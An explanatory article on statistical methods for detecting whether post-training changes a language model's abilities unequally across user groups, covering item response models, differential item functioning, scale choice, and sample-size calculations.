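# Detecting whether post-training changes a model's capabilities unequally across groups of users

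## How an average gain can hide different effects on different users

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Post-training is all the training after that, which teaches the model to follow instructions, answer in ways people prefer and solve problems. To see whether post-training worked, developers usually run the same test on checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from before and after it and compare the average scores. The average can rise even when the model gets worse for some users. Detecting this requires separate scores for each user group, such as speakers of a dialect or people from one country, and careful interpretation of those scores.

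Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 800 written by speakers of the standard form of a language and 200 by speakers of a regional dialect. The standard speakers are the reference group, or baseline, and the dialect speakers are the focal group, which the evaluator compares with the baseline.

| Questions | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 from standard speakers | 480 (60%) | 560 (70%) | +10 points |
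| 200 from dialect speakers | 110 (55%) | 94 (47%) | −8 points |
| All 1,000 | 590 (59.0%) | 654 (65.4%) | +6.4 points |

A developer who read only the bottom row would correctly report a gain of 6.4 points but miss that the dialect speakers get 16 fewer right answers than before. The unequal change (the focal group's change minus the reference group's) is −18 points.

How well the average hides this depends on the mix of questions. With these two changes, the average rises as long as dialect questions make up less than five-ninths of the test. If they made up only 5%, the average would rise by almost 7 points even if the dialect score fell to zero.

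Real benchmarks have lopsided mixes too. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper against grading AI systems with human tests, give the example of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. It has 1,763 questions in law and 303 in chemistry. A plain average over all questions therefore favours a model that is good at law, even if it is much worse at chemistry. A gain of one percentage point in law offsets a loss of nearly six in chemistry. The same arithmetic applies when the groups are users rather than questions.

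### The stages of post-training

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or another model. In preference tuning, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely, either directly from the pairs or through a second model trained to predict the raters' choices. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. For math, the score may depend only on whether the final number matches an answer key, and for coding, only on whether the code passes its tests. Developers vary the order of these stages and often repeat them.

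Each stage of post-training can affect user groups differently. If nearly all the example answers respond to prompts in standard English, the model gets little practice with anything else. Raters who share a country and an education may prefer a tone, length or level of vocabulary that suits people like themselves. A reward based only on the final number gives full marks to a correct answer even if the explanation switches to English halfway through, leaving it of little use to a student who asked in Swahili. An evaluator still has to measure whether gaps between groups widen or narrow in a given model, because better reasoning might carry over to every group, and the group with the lowest starting score has the most room to improve.

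In *Validity*, a chapter on whether tests measure what they should, Truong and Koyejo (2026) treat supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as interventions on the causes of an ability, which in turn produces the scores. The chapter is part of *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook from Stanford's AIMS Lab. Evaluators can't observe the ability itself, so they have to infer it from answers.

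### From a table of responses to an estimate of ability

The data form a table with one row per examinee, one column per item (a question or task scored separately), and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for right or wrong. Some of these tables have many more columns than rows. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, the textbook chapter on such tables, the one for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has 48 models and 12,257 questions, while the one for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, has 134 systems and 500 tasks. Many tables also have empty cells. The table for LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming problems, has only 88.8% of its cells filled because older models took earlier, shorter versions of the test.

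An examinee can be a person working with a model, in which case the group label belongs to the person. It can also be a model working alone. The group label then belongs to the form of the item, that is, to the wording one user group would use, such as a translation or a dialect version. A tiny invented table of the second kind might look like this:

| Checkpoint and form | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total |
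|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, standard | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Before, dialect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| After, standard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| After, dialect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Before post-training, the two forms have the same total, but from different items. Four rows are far too few to conclude anything from that, but with many examinees such patterns become informative, and the totals alone would not show them.

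Item response models turn the table into estimates of ability. The simplest is the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model:

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

P is the probability of a correct answer, θ (theta) is the examinee's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Both θ and b are measured in logits, the logarithm of the odds of success. P is one half when ability equals difficulty, and an examinee with θ = 1.0 has P = σ(1.0 − 0.2) = 0.69 on an item with b = 0.2.

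The model assumes that, once θ is fixed, answers to different items are independent. Several questions on one reading passage can break that assumption. Under the model, the number of correct answers contains all the information the responses carry about ability, regardless of which items were answered correctly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* proves that, among models in which the chance of success depends only on θ − b, only the Rasch model has this property. So a developer who treats a plain average as a complete summary of ability is in effect assuming the Rasch model, usually without having tested whether it fits.

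The two-parameter model drops the assumption that all items separate strong from weak examinees equally well. It adds a discrimination a for each item:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

With the same θ = 1.0 and b = 0.2, and with a = 2, the probability is σ(1.6) = 0.83. High discrimination makes the curve of P against ability steeper. This matters for comparing changes. A gain of 0.5 in ability raises the log-odds by 1.0 on an item with a = 2, and by only 0.25 on an item with a = 0.5. If one user group's test happens to contain more of the flat items, its score will move less for the same change in ability. (A three-parameter model adds a floor for lucky guesses, around 0.25 when a question has four options.)

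The extra parameter, discrimination, seems to generalize poorly across languages, though. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted these models separately to each language version of a school mathematics benchmark, using the answers of 102 language models in 11 languages. They then measured how similar the item rankings were across languages, on a scale from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement on difficulty was well below 1, at 0.544 in the one-parameter model and 0.526 in the two-parameter model, and agreement on discrimination was lower still, at 0.185. Evaluators who compare language groups therefore have some reason to start with the one-parameter model and to distrust conclusions that assume discrimination estimates carry over between languages.

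### Impact, differential item functioning and measurement invariance

When two groups get different scores, the cause may lie in the groups or in the items. In *Part 2* of a workshop on the subject, Halpin treats these as two explanations that can both hold. Impact is a real difference between the groups in the ability that the test measures. Differential item functioning, or DIF, is a difference between groups in the chance of answering an item correctly among examinees of equal ability. If 70% of one group and 50% of another answer an item correctly, that alone is not evidence of DIF, because the first group may be more able.

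DIF comes in two kinds, and Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, a tutorial, plots a pair of curves for each.

- Uniform DIF favours the same group at every level of ability. In Briggs's plot both groups have a = 1.2, but the difficulty is 0 for the reference group and 0.8 for the focal group. At θ = 0 the chances of success are 0.50 and 0.28.
- Non-uniform DIF changes direction along the scale. Here both difficulties are 0 and the discriminations are 1.5 for the reference group and 0.6 for the focal group. At θ = 1 the reference group does better, 0.82 to 0.65. At θ = −1 it does worse, 0.18 to 0.35.

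Comparing groups' total scores is a poor way to detect differential item functioning (DIF). *Checking Equity*, a tutorial for people who write biology tests, analyzes a real test of how well students understand homeostasis, the body's self-regulation. Two groups had clearly different total scores, but the analysis found no biased items. In the tutorial's simulated data set, two groups had identical distributions of total scores even though some items were biased against one of them.

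DIF also doesn't prove that an item is unfair. The usual explanation for DIF is that the item draws on a second skill, and people have to judge whether that skill belongs in the test. *Checking Equity* describes an entrance exam for Czech medical schools in which women did better than equally able men on a question about childhood illnesses. The experts who reviewed the question attributed this to women spending more time with children, and the faculty kept it because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses. By contrast, a mathematics problem about working out a "tip" may be unfair to a student who understands percentages but is still learning English and doesn't know that meaning of the word.

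It can be harder to judge whether a test item is faulty when the test-taker is a language model. Suppose a model does the arithmetic correctly but misreads a problem written in dialect. The dialect is a flaw in the item if the evaluator wants to measure only arithmetic, but understanding it is part of the ability if the evaluator wants to know how well the model does arithmetic for the people who ask it to. The evaluator has to choose between these definitions before looking for differential item functioning (DIF), because the choice can determine whether an item counts as faulty.

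Measurement invariance is the corresponding condition for a whole test. The standard definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to earlier work by Mellenbergh. Let x be the responses, w the ability behind them and v whatever defines the groups. The test is measurement invariant when

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w) for all x, w and v,

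where F is the probability distribution of the responses. In words, once the ability is known, group membership adds nothing to a prediction of the responses. A single item with DIF is enough to break the condition. Meredith also warns against reading too much into a success: a test that is invariant between men and women may stop being so once the analyst divides each sex by age. By the same reasoning, invariance between English and Spanish forms would be no guarantee for the dialects within either language.

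Meredith places hardly any restriction on v, so it can include more than a language or a country. Wu, Li and Zumbo write mainly about comparisons between countries, but they note that their advice applies equally to groups created by an intervention and to the same respondents at different times. Post-training is an intervention, and a model before and after it resembles a respondent tested twice. With two user groups and two checkpoints, invariance therefore has to hold across all four combinations of group and checkpoint.

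### Where the methods came from

DIF methods developed in educational testing. Geisinger, in *The History of Bias Assessment in Educational and Psychological Testing*, dates the real start of research on test fairness to the early 1960s. Much of the later work took place at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. Zieky (2011), in *The Origins of Procedures for Using Differential Item Functioning Statistics*, describes how ETS came to adopt DIF statistics and the role of the Golden Rule case, a legal dispute over a licensing exam for insurance agents. Since the late 1980s, DIF statistics have helped to screen questions for the SAT, the American college admission test, through a method that compares groups' odds of success among candidates with similar total scores. Dorans (2013), in *ETS Contributions to the Quantitative Assessment of Item, Test, and Score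 Fairness*, reviews DIF alongside other fairness checks, including whether scores predict later performance, such as college results, equally well for different groups. DIF analysis spread slowly outside the large testing organisations. *Checking Equity* examined 22 articles on biology tests and found that none had used it.

Researchers have only recently begun to apply these methods to language models, mostly to compare other kinds of group. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compares humans with chatbots. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) compares families of models, such as Llama and Qwen. Zheng and Yang rescored models on the half of each benchmark with the least DIF between families, then examined pairs from different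 families whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other. On four of five benchmarks, between 31% and 47% of those pairs changed order, far more than when the models were rescored on random halves with the same make-up. The fifth benchmark showed no such excess. DIF can therefore affect which of two models with similar scores ranks higher, which matters because many of the changes an evaluator cares about after post-training are small.

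Dhar and colleagues compare language versions of one benchmark, which are closer to user groups. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, they traced the disagreement between languages to particular items that became easier or harder in translation. But they still compared many finished models with one another, so anyone following a single model through post-training has to adapt the method.

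### Comparable scores and changed capability

An evaluator needs to know whether scores are comparable across user groups and checkpoints, and whether the model's capability changed by different amounts for different groups. Tests of differential item functioning (DIF) and measurement invariance address the first question. Comparing the changes in ability across groups addresses the second, but the result means little unless the scores are comparable.

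If an item has difficulty b = 0 and the model's ability for a dialect group is θ = 0.5 before post-training, the chance of a correct answer is 0.62. If ability then falls to 0, the chance drops to 0.50. It also drops to 0.50 if ability stays at 0.5 but the dialect form of the item becomes harder, with b rising to 0.5, perhaps because the model has started to misread one phrase in it. The formula depends only on the difference θ − b, so a single item is not enough to tell a loss of ability from a change in the item.

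Testing more items helps distinguish a loss of ability from a misread phrase. A loss of ability lowers the log-odds of a correct answer on every item, for example by 0.5, whereas a misread phrase affects only the items that contain it. A differential item functioning (DIF) test flags nothing when ability falls this way, because examinees of equal ability still do equally well on each item, regardless of group. When a phrase is misread, the test flags a few items and the group's total score drops, even though its ability hasn't changed. A DIF result alone is therefore not evidence of whether capability changed.

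Differential item functioning (DIF) distorts the comparison between checkpoints less if it existed before post-training and stays the same size. If a dialect item is always harder by an amount d, its log-odds of success at each checkpoint under the one-parameter model are θ − b − d, where θ is the model's ability at that checkpoint and b is the item's baseline difficulty. Subtracting one checkpoint's log-odds from the other's cancels d, but subtracting percentages correct generally does not. DIF that post-training creates, removes or alters does distort the comparison.

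Chance variation can also look like a difference between groups. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of social-bias scores in different languages, guards against this by measuring how large a difference the same procedure produces when the language stays the same. That measurement provides a baseline for judging differences between languages.

However many items the test has, an evaluator cannot tell from the responses whether every dialect item became harder by 0.5 or ability fell by 0.5. More generally, Briggs notes that when all the items are biased against a group, no matching based on the test itself can distinguish bias from a real difference. Analysts therefore assume that some items, called anchor items, are free of DIF, and their conclusions depend on that assumption. Where it looks doubtful, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the test, such as whether dialect speakers complete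 fewer of their own tasks with the later checkpoint than with the earlier one.

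## The quantity to estimate and the number of items it needs

Write F₀ and F₁ for the focal group's score before and after post-training, and R₀ and R₁ for the reference group's. The unequal change is

U = (F₁ − F₀) − (R₁ − R₀)

Rearranging the terms shows that U is the change in the gap between the groups, (F₁ − R₁) − (F₀ − R₀), from before post-training to after. U also equals the focal group's final score minus the score it would have had if it had gained as much as the reference group. In the dialect example, that predicted score is 55 + 10 = 65%, and the actual score is 47%, which is 18 points lower.

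Without such a prediction, an audit can attribute a gap to post-training when the gap was already there. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) found the same mistake in audits of how language models treat people with two marginalised identities. Those audits often flag a combination of identities when it is further from the average than either identity alone, which happens even when the two separate effects simply add up. On 150 artificial data sets with no interaction between identities, this rule flagged an average of 66 of 738 combinations, while comparing each combination with the sum of its separate effects flagged an average of 0.09.

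U is what economists call a difference in differences. They usually use it when only one group receives a treatment, and the other group's change serves as an estimate of how the treated group would have changed without it. Here both groups get the new checkpoint. If the items and settings stay the same, each group's change is an effect of post-training, and U is the difference between the two effects.

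### Which quantity serves which decision

Three other quantities are easy to confuse with U. The table gives all four for the dialect example and for a second case, in which the reference group rises from 80% to 90% and the focal group from 40% to 55%.

| Quantity | Dialect example | Second case | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal change | −18 points | +5 points | Whether to revise a training stage because it widened a gap |
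| Final gap, F₁ − R₁ | −23 points | −35 points | Whether the model is good enough to offer to both groups |
| Change in the worst-off group | −8 points | +15 points | Whether to move the users who fare worst to the new checkpoint |
| Ratio of gains, focal to reference | −0.8 | 1.5 | Whether the groups share the benefit in the intended proportion |

In the second case post-training narrowed the gap, so the developer has no reason to attribute the disparity to it. A hospital choosing a model for both groups would still care more about the remaining 35-point gap.

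U can also be positive when both groups' scores fall. If the reference group's score drops by 10 points and the focal group's by 5, U is +5. Reports of U should therefore include both groups' changes.

The worst-off group may be different after post-training, so the change in its score needs a definition. Suppose one group goes from 50% to 65% and another from 55% to 52%. The lowest score has risen from 50% to 52%, but the second group has lost 3 points. A developer who has promised not to make things worse for anyone should compare each group's scores before and after post-training, instead of comparing the two minimums.

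The ratio of gains is the least reliable of the four. When the reference group's score barely changes, the denominator is close to zero, and a few more or fewer correct answers can change the ratio from 2 to 10 or −5. Two losses also produce a positive ratio, so losses of 4 and 2 points give the same result as gains of 4 and 2 points.

### Points and logits can disagree

Percentage points are only one possible scale. On the logit scale the second case looks different:

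| Group | Before | After | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80% | 90% | 10 | 0.81 |
| Focal | 40% | 55% | 15 | 0.61 |
| Unequal change | | | +5 | −0.20 |

The focal group gained more than the reference group in percentage points but less in logits. It ended at 55%, whereas an equal gain in points would have taken it to 50% and an equal gain in logits would have taken it to 60%.

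Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, invented results for a memory experiment in which people seemed to forget faster under one condition than another. He then drew four plausible curves relating the chance of recall to the quality of the stored memory. Two of the curves preserved the difference in forgetting, one removed it and one reversed it. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100 km trip, driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but driving at 70 instead of 60 saves only about 14. Whether the two increases are equal depends on whether they are measured in kilometres per hour or in minutes saved.

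The same thing happens with real test scores. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, Bond and Lang (2012) stretched parts of the score scale in ways that kept every child's rank, and the growth of the gap over the first school years shrank or reversed.

Some patterns survive every such transformation. Loftus calls them crossover interactions, and for two groups and two checkpoints they take two forms:

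- One group improves while the other gets worse. The dialect example is of this kind, so U is negative on any scale.
- The groups change places. If the focal group starts at 55% and ends at 60% while the reference group goes from 50% to 70%, U is again negative on any scale.

If both groups start at the same score, such as 50%, and the reference group ends higher, stretching the scale cannot change the sign of U. An evaluator can therefore avoid much of the argument about which scale to use by comparing the groups on sets of items where they start with equal scores. They should choose those items using one batch of answers and measure the change with another. Otherwise they will pick some items because the answers happened to be lucky or unlucky, and the scores on those items will move back toward their usual level on the second test even if the model has not changed.

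When no crossover occurs, the scale should depend on the decision being made. Points suit questions about outcomes, such as how many more correct answers 1,000 dialect speakers will get. Logits suit questions about ability, because under the Rasch model the same gain in ability adds the same number of logits on every item. If U has different signs on the two scales, evaluators should report that the focal group gained more on one scale and less on the other, and include all four scores.

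Some statisticians would call the result in points an error. In *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) simulated yes-or-no outcomes in which two causes added up exactly in logits, then analysed them with an ordinary linear model, which works in points. When about 88% of the outcomes were positive, the linear model often showed an interaction between the causes, and did so more often with larger samples. Logistic regression, which works in logits, kept false findings to the intended 5%. This is a strong reason not to read an interaction in points as a difference in how the causes work. But if one group gets 15 more answers right per hundred and the other gets 10, that is still a real difference that users will notice, whatever the result in logits.

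Economists face the same difficulty. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) proves that their key assumption, parallel trends, holds on every order-preserving scale only if the whole distribution of outcomes meets a condition that is often restrictive unless researchers assign the treatment at random. If each group has a distribution of scores, such as one score per user, the evaluator can add a measure that depends only on rank, so no order-preserving rescaling can change it. Ho (2009), in *A Nonparametric Framework for Comparing Trends and Gaps Across Tests*, develops such measures for gaps and for trends in gaps.

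The figures above are logits of a group's average score, and a change in them equals the gain in ability only if all the items are equally hard. Suppose a model's ability rises by 1 logit. On a test where every item starts at 50%, the score rises to 73%, a gain of 1 logit. On a test where half the items start at 90% and half at 10%, the average also starts at 50% but rises only to 60%, a gain of 0.39 logits. Two groups whose items differ in their spread of difficulty can therefore show different gains from the same improvement, in both points and logits. To measure ability, an evaluator should fit a statistical model to the individual responses instead of transforming the averages.

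### Floors, ceilings and guessing

A group that starts at 98% can't gain more than 2 points. If the other group starts at 60% and gains 10 points, U in points partly measures how much each group could still improve. Rohrer and Arslan list such floors and ceilings in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* among the situations where an interaction can appear or disappear depending on the scale.

Logits have no hard limit, but they become very imprecise when scores are near 0% or 100%. On a test of 100 items, going from 98 to 99 correct is a gain of 0.70 logits, about the same as going from 50 to 67, and at 100 correct the logit is infinite. With 500 items, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of a logit is about 0.09 at a score of 50% and 0.32 at 98%. The practical remedy is to include harder items, so that neither group is close to the limit at either checkpoint. However,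 Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that visible floors and ceilings are only a symptom, and that different scales can give conflicting results in the middle of the range as well.

Guessing raises the floor. If the chance of guessing correctly is c (0.25 with four options), and a share q of the items is truly known, the expected score is c + (1 − c)q. Solving for q in the second case gives:

| Group | Known before | Known after | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
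|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 73.3% | 86.7% | 13.3 | 0.86 |
| Focal | 20.0% | 40.0% | 20.0 | 0.98 |

The correction multiplies every gain in points by the same factor, 1.33, so it can't change the sign of U in points. In logits it does change the sign, moving the focal group from 0.20 behind to 0.12 ahead. The correction assumes that a model picks each option equally often when it guesses, which may be wrong for a given model. Open-ended items don't need the correction.

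Coarse scoring has a similar effect. When Rahul and colleagues rounded their artificial answers to the few steps of a questionnaire scale, the rounding created interactions, and even their own method produced at least one false flag in 20% of the data sets.

### How many items an unequal change needs

Suppose each group has 500 items, and the evaluator gives the same items to both checkpoints. In each group 15% of the items turn from wrong to right and 5% turn from right to wrong, for a net gain of 10 points. Score each item's change as +1, −1 or 0. The variance of the change is

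V = 0.15 + 0.05 − (0.15 − 0.05)² = 0.19

The standard error of one group's gain is √(0.19/500), or 1.9 points. For U, the errors of the two gains combine:

SE(U) = √(0.19/500 + 0.19/500) = 0.028, or 2.8 points

By convention, evaluators accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance, or power, of finding one that does. The smallest true effect that satisfies both is (1.96 + 0.84) times the standard error, which comes to 7.7 points. Turning the formula around gives the number of items needed to find an effect of size δ:

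n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.19 + 0.19) / δ²

For 3 points, n is about 3,300 items per group.

With groups of equal size, the standard error of U is twice that of the average gain over all 1,000 items. Detecting an unequal change therefore takes four times as many items as detecting an average gain of the same size. A test large enough to show that post-training worked on average may be much too small to show whether one group gained more than another.

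A test with too few items can exaggerate an unequal change as well as miss it. If the true unequal change is 5 points, the design above detects it only about 44% of the time. An estimate must be at least 5.4 points to reach significance, so whenever the design detects the change, it overstates it. A nonsignificant result doesn't show that the groups gained equally.

The design matters as much as the number of items. All the rows below use the same rates of change as the example.

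| Design | Standard error of U | Smallest effect found with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 500 items per group | 2.8 points | 7.7 points |
| 500 per group, but new items for the second checkpoint | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| 800 reference items and 200 focal items | 3.4 | 9.7 |
| 500 per group, in sets of five related questions | 4.1 | 11.5 |
| 500 problems, each in both groups' forms | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| 3,300 items per group | 1.1 | 3.0 |

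The row with new items assumes scores of 60% before post-training and 70% after. It shows how many more items are needed when the two checkpoints answer different ones, because some items in the second set will be easier or harder by luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls pairing a "free" reduction in error because it requires no extra answers. In his example, finding a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions. Under the same conditions, finding a 3-point difference between two groups' changes takes about twice as many questions in each group.

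The row with 800 and 200 items uses as many items as the first row but divides them inefficiently. Most of the error comes from the smaller group, and adding reference items, however many, could not bring the smallest detectable effect below 8.6 points. An evaluator with money for more items should nearly always spend it on the smaller group.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) provides a rule of thumb for checking whether these rates of change are realistic. It compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models of similar accuracy p is usually close to p(1 − p). At 65% accuracy that is 0.23, a little more than the 0.19 used here, and it would raise the 7.7 points to about 8.4. The best source for V is still a pilot run with the evaluator's own checkpoints.

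Large benchmarks have this problem too. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant after a correction for all 36 comparisons between models. A paired test might have confirmed some of them, but it requires each model's answers to individual questions, and only the average scores were available. These gaps were between whole models, and most tests have far fewer items than MMLU for any one group of users.

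All of these standard errors treat the items as a sample from a larger supply of similar ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, calls performance on that larger supply "generalized accuracy" and performance on the fixed list of items "benchmark accuracy". Intervals for benchmark accuracy are narrower because they leave out the error that comes from sampling the items. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Someone who wants to know how well a model serves dialect speakers needs the larger standard error, because those speakers will ask questions that aren't in the benchmark.

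### Matched forms and repeated answers

In a matched design, each problem appears in both groups' forms, such as a standard and a dialect version. For each problem, the evaluator subtracts the reference form's change from the focal form's change, which gives a number between −2 and 2. The average of these numbers is U, and their standard deviation divided by √n is its standard error. If a problem became easier in both forms, the shared change cancels. When changes in the two forms correlate at 0.5, the smallest detectable effect falls from 7.7 to 5.5 points, the same reduction as from doubling the number of items.

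The correlation may be lower than that, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If a model with a 70% chance of answering an item correctly is tested twice with no training in between, it will go from right to wrong 21% of the time and from wrong to right another 21%. These random changes inflate V, and because they are independent in the two forms, they also lower the correlation between the forms.

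The evaluator can reduce it by asking each checkpoint each question K times and averaging the scores. Miller splits the variance of a change into two parts:

V = ω² + (σ₀² + σ₁²)/K

Here ω² is the variance of the true change across items, and σ₀² and σ₁² are the average variances of repeated answers to one item at the two checkpoints. Collecting more answers per item reduces the contribution of σ₀² and σ₁² but does not affect ω². In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from 1 to 10 answers per question cut the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

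Suppose that, of the variance of 0.19, random answers account for 0.14 and true differences between items for 0.05. The true changes in the two forms correlate at 0.8. With 500 problems, the smallest detectable unequal changes are then:

| | One answer per item | Five answers per item |
|---|---|---|
| Unmatched items | 7.7 points | 4.9 points |
| Matched forms | 6.9 points | 3.5 points |

Matching alone helps little here because randomness in the answers limits the observed correlation to about 0.2. It helps much more once averaging has removed most of that randomness.

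Wang's measurements suggest that this split is plausible. Randomness in the models' answers usually contributed more error than the choice of questions. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, between two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, the error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from random answers. Averaging over five successive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Averaging will probably help less when comparing a base model with its fully post-trained successor, because they are less alike than two such runs. An evaluator should therefore measure both sources of error for that comparison in a pilot.

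Miller advises against trying to remove the randomness by setting the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are, to zero. Doing so can change the model's average score. For example, if its chance of being right on true-or-false questions is spread evenly between one third and one, it averages 67% at normal temperature and 75% at zero, because at zero it always answers correctly the items on which its chance was above 50%. The change may differ between the two groups or the two checkpoints, and any difference would affect U.

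### Related items count for less

An evaluator who collects five answers to each of 500 items and treats them as 2,500 independent observations will get a standard error that is too small, because answers to the same item are correlated. The same problem arises with several questions about one passage or many prompts from one person.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes evaluation data as nested, with repeats inside items, items inside subjects and subjects inside broader domains. It recommends a multilevel model that estimates every layer at once. A simpler remedy is clustered standard errors, which treat each passage or person as the independent unit. When Miller compared these with ordinary standard errors on results from Anthropic's models, the clustered errors were 3.05 times as large on DROP, where many questions share a passage, 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which poses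 the same school mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

When all clusters have the same size m, and changes within a cluster correlate at r, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. For sets of five questions with r = 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so 500 items are equivalent to about 227 independent ones. If 25 dialect speakers wrote 20 prompts each, even a correlation of 0.1 would give a factor of 2.9, making the 500 prompts equivalent to about 172 independent ones. More prompts from the same 25 people would help very little.

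Clusters that span both groups make the estimate of U more precise. MGSM's translations make the overall average less certain than it would be with the same number of unrelated questions. But in a comparison of two languages, the translations are matched forms, so whatever the versions of a problem share cancels out of the difference. To account for both effects, the evaluator can add up the changes within each cluster, with a minus sign for the reference group, and calculate the error from the variation between clusters. Or they can repeatedly resample whole clusters at random and measure how much U varies, as Chandrahas's software does for single scores.

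Using another language model to grade the answers adds further error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between such graders adds variance that more items do not reduce. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors that ignored the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions were 53% to 70% too small in his applications. As with DIF, if a single grader marks dialect answers harshly, the effect cancels in U when it lowers scores by the same number of points at both checkpoints. It does not cancel if the later checkpoint's style changes how the grader scores one group's answers.

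### Two separate tests don't test the difference

If the reference group's gain is significant and the focal group's isn't, that doesn't show that post-training helped only the reference group. Many analysts draw this conclusion after testing each group's gain on its own.

Testing each group's gain separately can suggest an unequal change where there is none. Suppose 100 of 800 reference items change from wrong to right and 60 change from right to wrong, while 25 of 200 focal items change from wrong to right and 15 change from right to wrong. Both groups gain exactly 5 points, so U is zero. But the reference group's gain is 3.2 standard errors from zero, which is significant, while the focal group's is 1.6, which is not, because the focal group has fewer items. Separate tests can also miss an unequal change. With 500 items in each group, gains of 14 and 5 points are both significant, but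 they differ by 9 points, which is more than three times the standard error of the difference.

The error is common even where the difference between groups is the main point of a study. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 papers whose titles claimed that an effect depended on sex. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested males and females separately and treated a difference in significance as a difference in effect. In only 48 had they compared the effects statistically and found what the title claimed. In 18 others, they had made the comparison and found no significant difference, despite the claim in the title.

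The correct approach is a single test of U divided by its standard error. On the logit scale, the equivalent is to test the interaction between group and checkpoint in a logistic regression on the individual responses, allowing for repeated items and clusters, for example with a mixed model. An evaluator who makes this comparison for many groups also has to correct for the number of tests. On either scale, the 95% interval is more useful than knowing only whether the result is significant. In the dialect example, if 15% of the standard items changed from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, while 6% of the dialect items changed from wrong to right and 14% from right to wrong, the standard error of U is 3.5 points and the interval runs from about −25 to −11. Even −11 points would be a substantial loss on the dialect items relative to the standard ones.

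## Representing user groups in the test

In the dialect example, 200 of the 1,000 questions came from dialect speakers, but a real evaluator has to decide how to represent those speakers in the test. The speakers can use the model themselves, or the evaluator can supply questions in their wording or state in the prompt who is asking. These options vary widely in cost. Each also introduces another difference between the groups, which an evaluator can mistake for an effect of post-training.

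### Three layouts for the data

| Layout | Rows of the response table | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users as examinees | People from each group, each working with one checkpoint | Whether people in each group get more done with the later checkpoint | Whether the model or the user caused a failure |
| Many models as examinees | Dozens of models, each answering every group's form of the same items | Which forms are unusually hard or easy for models in general | What one training run did to one model |
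| One before-and-after pair | Two checkpoints, each answering every group's form | The unequal change in this model on items like these | Whether another model would change in the same way |

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used real people but tested only one model. The researchers recruited about 40 people for most combinations of dialect and age in the United States, and about 40 young adults each in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four customer-service tasks, such as returning an order, by chatting with an agent running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agent completed 50.6% of the tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American English.

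To measure an unequal change this way, an evaluator would need a second set of people for the second checkpoint and would have to assign people to checkpoints at random within each group, because the keenest users would probably pick the newer model if they could choose. With 40 people per group at each checkpoint, four tasks per person and success rates near 50%, the smallest unequal change the test could detect with 80% power is about 22 points, even if each person's four tasks are treated as independent. Detecting a 5-point change would take about 3,100 people in total.

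Failures are also hard to attribute to either the user or the model. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with real users and blamed the user alone for 62% and the agent alone for 24%. The failures blamed on users still matter to an evaluator, because a better model might have asked for the detail the user left out.

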